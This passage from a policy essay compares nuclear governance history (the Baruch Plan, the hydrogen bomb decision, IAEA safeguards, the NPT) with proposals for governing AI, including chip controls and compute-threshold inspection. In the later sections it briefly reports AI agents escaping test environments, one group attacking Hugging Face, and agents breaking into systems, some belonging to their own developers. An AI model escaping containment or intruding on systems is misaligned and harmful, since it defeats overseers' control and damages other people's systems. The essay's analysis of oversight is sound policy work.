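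The opponents lobbied legislators and talked to the press. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to help make its case. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" had begun to overhaul the bill, and that some scientists talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown. President Truman, who had asked Congress to pass the bill quickly, withdrew his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that gave control to civilians. Groves opposed it as too weak on security, according to a history published by Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

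The Atomic Energy Act created a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A General Advisory Committee of nine outside experts advised the commission on scientific and technical matters. Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The Joint Committee could also write legislation, which made it unusually powerful.

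Congress made the decision, and the scientists' campaign clearly helped to change it. Several legislators agreed with them that military control was contrary to American tradition. The scientists had less success on secrecy, since the final Act allowed the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, a far harsher punishment than the one they had protested against.

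The secrecy rules soon got in the way of the commission's own work. In September 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactivity that suggested a Soviet bomb test. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, says the general manager feared that asking Britain to collect samples might violate the Act. He asked anyway, because the radioactive air was about to pass over Britain.

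### An international authority, 1946

In January 1946 the State Department asked Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to lead a committee on international control of atomic energy. The committee sought advice from five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them and supplied many of the ideas.

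The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that if countries were allowed to run their own enrichment plants and large reactors, inspection alone could never reliably show that these were not secretly supplying a weapons programme. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving countries only safer activities such as medical research. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need evidence of its purpose.

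The authority would also spread its plants among countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but other countries would have plants too, and they would have some warning before that government could build bombs.

The report said little about punishing violators. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, thought this a serious omission. He added swift penalties and insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He was also less keen than the consultants on international ownership of mines. Like them, he proposed that the United States give up its bombs only in stages, as the control system came into operation.

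Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

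Acheson and Lilienthal blamed the Soviet refusal on Baruch's attack on the veto, which was the Soviet Union's main protection in an organisation where the United States usually had a majority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises two other accounts. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and Zaidi and Dafoe also point to Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The plan's staged timetable supports Boudreaux and colleagues' account, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign officials while the United States still had the only bombs.

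Stalin's own plans probably best explain why the Baruch Plan failed. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote on the plan. Milder wording on penalties seems unlikely to have persuaded him to hand that work to an international body. But nobody can be certain, because the United States never formally offered the plan without Baruch's changes.

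### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about two years earlier than American intelligence had predicted. Officials in Washington turned their attention to a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

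The General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October, gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Builders could make the explosion larger by adding deuterium, which was cheap, until the bomb became too big to deliver.

All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build the super, because its power to kill civilians outweighed any military advantage. They argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned the weapon on ethical grounds, but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a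 test that broke the pledge. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe, but had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should refrain from developing the weapon.

They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report urged the commission to study how to produce more bomb material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons.

Lilienthal (1949) told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the commissioners had split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against development. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than one to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and develop the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Two weeks later, in *Letter to President Harry S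 Truman*, Strauss (1949) urged development "at highest priority", subject to the views of the defence and state departments.

Senator McMahon, who had fought for civilian control and now chaired the Joint Committee, sent Truman a long letter in favour of the hydrogen bomb, known as the "super". He accused the scientists of contradicting themselves by calling the super uniquely destructive while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could do the same job. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one super might. But he acknowledged that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. The scientists could hold without contradiction that the extra power would kill many more people but add little military value.

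The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and said American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, an encyclopedia article, reports that they also complained that scientists had no business suggesting strategy. The complaint was partly unfair, because the Atomic Energy Commission had asked its advisers about the country's defence and security, which physics alone could not settle.

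Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now secretary of state, to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. According to people who were there, Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb and decided to go ahead when they said it could. Lilienthal explained his doubts but did not change the decision.

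In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The same day, he told the secretaries of state and defence to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet atomic bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, as The New York Review of Books recounts. The secretaries' report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, could have tested the military case for the weapon, but it was not ready until April, after he had given the order.

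The physicist Herbert York, a former director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, later reviewed the dispute in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged the overruled advice basically correct. The advisers had been right that a bomb was feasible within five years, as the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. But they were too optimistic about the Soviet Union. The six members of the majority had thought it uncertain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. It tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The commissioners had warned Truman that Soviet scientists could probably work about as fast as American ones.

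Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint in developing the weapon as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account counts against the hope that the United States could have led by example. It does not settle whether the country could have safely relied on its large stock of atomic bombs while holding off on the hydrogen bomb.

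### Advice under secrecy

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but kept his security clearance and continued to consult for the government. In November 1953 William Borden, a former staff director of the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb, now chaired the commission and told Oppenheimer of the charges.

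A three-member board held a closed hearing in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct on the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting, but cited Oppenheimer's associations and defects in his character rather than the hydrogen bomb. The government did have one serious fact against Oppenheimer, who admitted lying to wartime security officers about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

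The case shows how vulnerable an adviser on secret matters is. An official who withdraws the adviser's clearance also cuts off their access to the facts, and the adviser cannot answer fully in public without breaking the law. Later advisers may have kept quiet as a result, though few records would show this.

Secrecy had already weakened the debate in 1949, because advisers were guessing at facts that other offices had. Hewlett and Duncan describe how Johnson kept commission officials out of military planning, so people who understood the bombs had little chance to question how many the military needed. That autumn, McMahon told Truman that the stockpile might prove too small, though his committee had no access to stockpile figures.

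Some of the secrecy was justified, because technical details could help a rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed in January 1950 that he had spied for the Soviet Union. But the commission told Truman that scientists already knew the general principles of the super so well that public discussion would reveal no secrets, and the advisory committee wanted him to publish enough for people to understand the choice. Truman instead asked, in a letter to Lilienthal on 31 January, that no further official information be released, according to an archive's summary, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Americans had first heard of the weapon three months earlier, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a sponsor of the 1945 bill, mentioned it on television.

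### The agency and the treaty

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share peaceful nuclear technology through an international agency. Governments spent more than two years negotiating its statute, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. It mainly helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. It relies on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's consultants distrusted because, unlike the authority proposed in 1946, it does not own the world's uranium or run its enrichment plants.

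By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 or more nuclear powers by the 1970s. American and Soviet negotiators wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of the bomb.

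The treaty is a bargain between those five countries and everyone else. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Countries without the bomb pressed for both concessions during the talks but did not get a deadline for disarmament.

Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. The treaty deserves part of the credit, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb. Its critics object that it gives permanent privileges to the countries that tested first. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

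### How safeguards work

The agency's checks on a country without nuclear weapons, called safeguards, follow a sequence:

1. The country declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it.
2. Plant operators record what arrives, leaves and remains, and they regularly measure their stock. The government sends the accounts to the agency.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's records, weigh and sample material, and check the seals and cameras they installed on earlier visits.
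4. The agency asks the country to explain any discrepancy and can request further inspections.
5. If the problem remains, the agency's director general informs its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. When the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 45 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

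The agency judges such a gap against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. Some physicists consider 8 kg too high because a skilled designer can make a bomb with less.

Even a loss of 8 kg is hard to detect in a large plant. If a plant handles 1,000 kg a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, they could be off by 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also depend on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

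Inspections worked well in South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used years of production records from its enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons material it had made, then compared the result with what remained. They found no sign that it had kept any for a weapon. However, South Africa had decided to disarm before the inspections began, and it opened sites beyond those it was required to show.

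Safeguards failed in Iraq. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in place, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had not declared, some of them at the research centre the inspectors visited. The inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider access. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional agreement under which countries disclose more and inspectors can visit more places, but each country chooses whether to sign it.

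The last step, punishing violations, depends on politics. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, after inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. The council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a bomb. Any of the five permanent members can still veto a penalty, as Bernard Baruch feared in 1946.

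### Separating the promoter from the regulator

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission had acquired a similar combination of tasks. The 1946 Act had left open how valuable atomic energy would be for civilian use. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 and, as *Atomic Energy Acts* describes, told the commission to direct the development of atomic energy so that it contributed as much as possible to the country's welfare. The commission was now supposed to persuade companies to build nuclear power stations and also to decide whether those stations were safe.

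This arrangement was defensible because hardly anyone outside the commission understood reactors in the 1950s, and the people who developed them knew best what could go wrong. But a strict safety ruling could delay an industry that the commission had a duty to build up. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted nuclear power, though both still answered to the same commissioners.

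Confidence in the commission fell in the early 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not properly considered the environmental effects of new plants. At hearings that began the next year, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its emergency cooling standards would prevent a meltdown. Their doubts were harder to dismiss than those of critics outside government, who had said much the same.

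Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and weapons production. Safety was part of the reason for the change, but after the 1973 oil embargo Presidents Nixon and Ford also wanted an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy.

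The split removed a conflict of duties, but many of the same officials moved to the new regulator. A presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station found that the regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Critics, including the industry, later complained that the regulator had become too slow and cautious. In 2024 Congress ordered it to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

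## Whether nuclear institutions fit AI

Researchers have searched this history for lessons about AI, and their proposals include inspectors for data centres and a non-proliferation treaty for chips. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field, then found more in their reference lists. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in any depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

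She sorted the works by the problem they address. Some study how scientists and governments handled nuclear fission before they knew where it would lead. Others apply Cold War ideas about arms races and deterrence to the rivalry between the United States and China. A third group proposes international institutions and agreements. The newest works mostly concern safety rules within one country, such as whether AI developers should insure against a catastrophe, as nuclear power station operators do.

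Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts for describing how rivals behave. It can also make a radical idea respectable, since American officials once seriously proposed putting the world's dangerous nuclear plants under an international body. And it can help people avoid mistakes, as in an example she takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, so Ord expects a leading AI project to leak too, with rivals close behind. Its developers would then have little time for safety work at the end, so he argues that they should not postpone it. His argument depends on how secrets leak from large projects and doesn't require AI models to resemble bombs.

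Hatz argues persuasively that nuclear history offers warnings for AI. However, her review cannot show how often the comparison misleads, because she selected works whose authors had already drawn lessons from nuclear history. Copying a nuclear institution also requires a closer similarity between AI and nuclear technology than heeding a warning does, because inspectors must have something they can check.

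### What each proposal would decide

By 2023 there were 49 proposals for new international AI institutions, according to *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023). Many follow non-nuclear models, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Those that draw on the nuclear age and its large laboratories would settle quite different questions.

| Proposal | Model | What it would decide | Who would decide |
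|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Whether countries and developers follow common safety rules | Inspectors report, and member states respond |
| Treaty trading restraint for access | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Which countries may buy advanced chips | Countries that make the chips, on the agency's findings |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Which frontier models to train, and who may use them | Governments that pay for it |
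| "Chips for Peace" | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" | Common safety rules, how to share benefits, and which countries go without chips | The United States and its allies |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Mutual assured destruction | When a rival's AI project has gone too far | Each government for itself |

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that participating countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that stay outside. Eisenhower made his "Atoms for Peace" offer to the whole United Nations, and the Soviet Union joined the resulting agency. O'Keefe would instead begin with the United States and its democratic allies, who could agree sooner. But China would probably see the plan as an extension of the chip controls it already opposes.

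The sabotage proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who chaired the US commission on AI and national security. As Hatz summarises it, if rival powers can each disable the other's AI infrastructure, neither will risk trying to dominate through superintelligence. It needs no treaty or inspectors, which makes it attractive to governments that distrust each other. It is also the most dangerous of the five proposals. Both sides in the Cold War would have recognised a nuclear attack, but a government would have to guess from intelligence reports whether a rival's training run threatened it, and a wrong guess could start a conflict.

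The idea of an agency has gained political support in 2026. In September a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to head the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, along with mandatory risk assessments before release, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

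### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme, which combines several of these proposals. Its four institutions reinforce one another, and the reward for taking part in any of them is access to advanced chips.

Belfield starts with national law, which would at first only require a developer to notify its government of a planned frontier training run. Later, the developer might have to show in advance that the run was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power station does, and wait for approval. It would also have to protect its models better. In 2024, Belfield noted, no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Data centres would report how customers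 used their chips, and independent testers would examine each model before release. A company that refused to cooperate could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of chips.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules, check compliance and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Belfield expected it to grow out of the government testing institutes and the AI summits. At first, its staff might only compare what companies published with what they had promised. Inspections of data centres would come last, and he warned that they could take many years to set up, since the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

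Under the third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location or stops them working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. Stockpiling chips would not help a country for long, because they fall behind the most advanced ones within a few years.

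Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build a computing centre and train frontier models there together. Belfield models this project on the F-35 fighter programme. He thinks CERN is a poor comparison because its physics has few military uses. The US government would make the main decisions, while allies and companies could object or leave. He ranks this partnership against purely private and purely national projects on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he acknowledges that experts disagree.

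Belfield's gradual approach is sensible, because a registry of chips or a shared safety test would be useful even if the later stages never happened. But the United States, the country that matters most, has already moved backwards on the first stage. Four months after Belfield published the scheme, President Trump revoked the duty to report large training runs.

The reward has also become less dependable. Belfield assumed that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips and could offer them in return for good regulation. But neither the H200 sales it has approved for China nor the November rule on data centres abroad depends on how safely customers train models.

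The greatest weakness is China's absence, since both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield thought the agency would probably consist of American allies, because of general hostility, fear of Chinese espionage and China's objections to the chip controls. He added that his agreement would let China regain access to chips if it accepted verification. That is better for China than a permanent ban, but it would have to open its data centres to an agency that its main rival had designed.

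### Testing the comparison

A frontier training run depends on thousands of advanced chips much as a bomb depends on plutonium or enriched uranium. Belfield argues that the chips are easier to control. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. Belfield answers that a finished model may be software, but producing one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy.

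His answer holds until somebody publishes or steals the model. Inspectors may notice that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a plant, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that chips are smuggled too. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes fears that restrictions alone drive AI into places that nobody supervises. He would let weights circulate and put the checks in the chips, under an institution with a role similar to the IAEA's.

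Chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, but a very large cluster is hard to hide. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early.

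Inspectors could find the cluster and still miss important risks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, so an inspector who checked only the size of training runs would have had no reason to intervene. In an open letter in October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would initially have to keep frontier models off outside networks. These rules would resemble safety rules for a nuclear plant more than accounting for its plutonium.

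Another difference is that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies drive AI, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes in its account of an expert meeting. Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because the IAEA also inspects nuclear plants that companies own. Governments have agreed to let inspectors in and can make the owners comply. An AI agency would depend on similar national laws, and the United States has no federal law that would open a developer's data centre to international inspectors. Companies would also worry about their trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors could examine only randomly chosen chips, and only for tampering with the monitoring hardware.

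AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, so an undeclared stock is suspicious in itself. A chip that helps train a dangerous model could help a hospital read scans the next day. Belfield replies that the controls would leave most computing alone, because the most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he looks instead to how genetic engineering is governed.

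It is harder to decide how powerful AI must be before controls apply. AI Frontiers points out that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas acquiring a first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once. Legislators often set limits on gradual scales, as they do with speed, but a country that stops just below an AI limit keeps nearly all the advantage of one just above it, so rivals will argue about every adjustment.

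Several researchers in Hatz's review add that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Belfield hoped that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence, and the two international scientific assessments now supply some of it. Agreement about a danger also achieves less than this objection implies. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but they still could not agree on how to control it.

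AI's speed of change is a bigger problem. Belfield argued that an agency could keep up because a new generation of frontier models arrived only every year or two. But in 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, all within months. Progress also makes the quantity inspectors would measure less meaningful each year.

### What an inspector could calculate

Suppose an agency must be told about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Its inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and want to know how long such a run would take there:

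Training days = C / (N × p × u × 86,400)

C is the compute for the whole run, N is the number of chips, and p is the number of operations a chip can do per second at full speed. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, and u is the share of full speed they achieve. A day has 86,400 seconds.

If u is 0.4, a data centre with 30,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, performs 1.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, or about 1.04 × 10²⁴ per day. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 96 days.

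An inspector can use this result much as a nuclear inspector uses a plant's accounts. If the operator shows that the chips served customers for all but 60 days of the year, the remaining time was enough for only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold. If the operator can't account for 120 days, the inspector should ask questions. The estimate is rough because u depends on the engineers' skill. The run would take 77 days at u = 0.5 and 129 days at u = 0.3. The operator could also spread the run over several sites, so inspectors would need accounts from all of them.

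Better algorithms weaken the method over time. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to produce a model with the same abilities. The rate is an assumption, but it shows how quickly the numbers move:

| Years later | Compute for the same abilities | Days on 30,000 chips | Chips for a 96-day run | IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 96 | 30,000 | 8 kg |
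| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 32 | 10,000 | 8 kg |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 3,300 | 8 kg |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 1,100 | 8 kg |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 370 | 8 kg |

In the third year, the training run would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the fourth, it would need fewer than about 750 chips, the number at which the November export rule applies. Better bomb design, by contrast, cannot keep cutting the plutonium a bomb needs by two-thirds every year.

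A fixed compute threshold therefore cannot contain a particular ability for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours a global system that could halt large training runs altogether, though it concedes that progress would soon make any fixed number obsolete. It proposes that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. But the number of data centres above the limit would then grow each year until inspectors were visiting universities and ordinary businesses.

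Inspection could still be useful, because new abilities would tend to appear first in the largest clusters, and an agency would have few of those to watch. The largest developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they can use their extra chips to train more capable models. In the example, inspectors would have about three years between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point at which a cluster of 1,100 chips could reproduce it. Software makers could use that time to repair the flaws such a model finds. The delay is less helpful against biological weapons, because defences take longer to build. It disappears if someone publishes or steals the first model's weights, and distillation can shorten it.

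Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over distant sites. Inspections of large clusters are still worth having because they can provide warning and time. But they cannot give governments a quantity to monitor for decades, as safeguards on plutonium do.

### What rivals would have to agree on

Even reliable inspectors could work only where governments let them in. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study of nuclear history Hatz summarises, think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see a benefit in joint restraint. They base this on the contrast between the failed Baruch Plan and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also warn that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. That warning applies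 to Belfield's allied project and to "Chips for Peace".

In nuclear strategy, a situation is stable if neither side expects to gain by striking first. An equivalent for AI might be a belief, shared by two rival countries, that neither would become defenceless if the other's models were six months ahead. Governments that believed this could slow down without fearing for their security. As long as each thinks a short lead could be decisive, accepting a limit on training looks dangerous.

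The United States and China now share a danger, because in 2026 models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot got out of test environments. Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist, wrote in Foreign Affairs on 3 December that agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have also broken into systems, in some cases their own developer's. Both governments now have a reason to want warnings, and they have announced a channel for them.

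But governments can share a fear of accidents without agreeing about stability. A government can worry that its AI agents will escape and still believe that it must have the best ones. Trump rejected global regulation on the day he met Xi in November, and the United States and China both tightened or proposed export controls that autumn. Trager sees little hope at present for a binding treaty on the pace of development, because each country thinks it has to outdo the other. In October, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because it is difficult to control how the technology spreads.

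A worse scare might change this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. No AI incident has brought two governments close to war. Cooperation on safety is also difficult. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Explaining how to contain an AI agent could likewise reveal what the agent can do.

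Trager's alternative is an international body that sets standards for AI, modelled partly on the bodies that do this for global finance. These usually write common rules and leave national regulators to enforce them. The United States and China could accept the same test of whether an AI agent can escape without agreeing on which of them should lead, and experts could revise the test every few months. Neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors, so each would have to trust the other's regulator to report a failed test.

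## Lessons from biology, chemistry and export controls

Governments had a head start with nuclear technology, but not with genetic engineering, industrial chemicals or software. Universities and companies already had these technologies when officials began trying to control them, as they now have AI.

### Rules attached to grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk, and that a few experiments should still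 wait.

The scientists at Asilomar could not punish anyone who ignored their principles. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned those principles into detailed guidelines, which the NIH director issued in June 1976. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose their NIH grants. In 1981 NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission.

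The guidelines covered universities that took NIH money for this kind of research, but not companies that took none. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to bind companies but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding in 1977 on everyone doing this research in the city, including companies. It acted on the advice of a board of local residents.

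*International AI Institutions* cites researchers who looked for voluntary rules that could offer lessons for AI and counted the Asilomar guidelines among the more successful. The guidelines worked, but in favourable conditions. Most early experimenters needed NIH's money, and the feared accidents did not happen, so NIH could relax the rules before companies had much reason to resist them. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, but the companies that now build frontier models do not depend on a public funder that could enforce those principles.

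NIH is now replacing the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years. But the policy would still be a condition of funding, as in 1976, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

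### The bird flu papers

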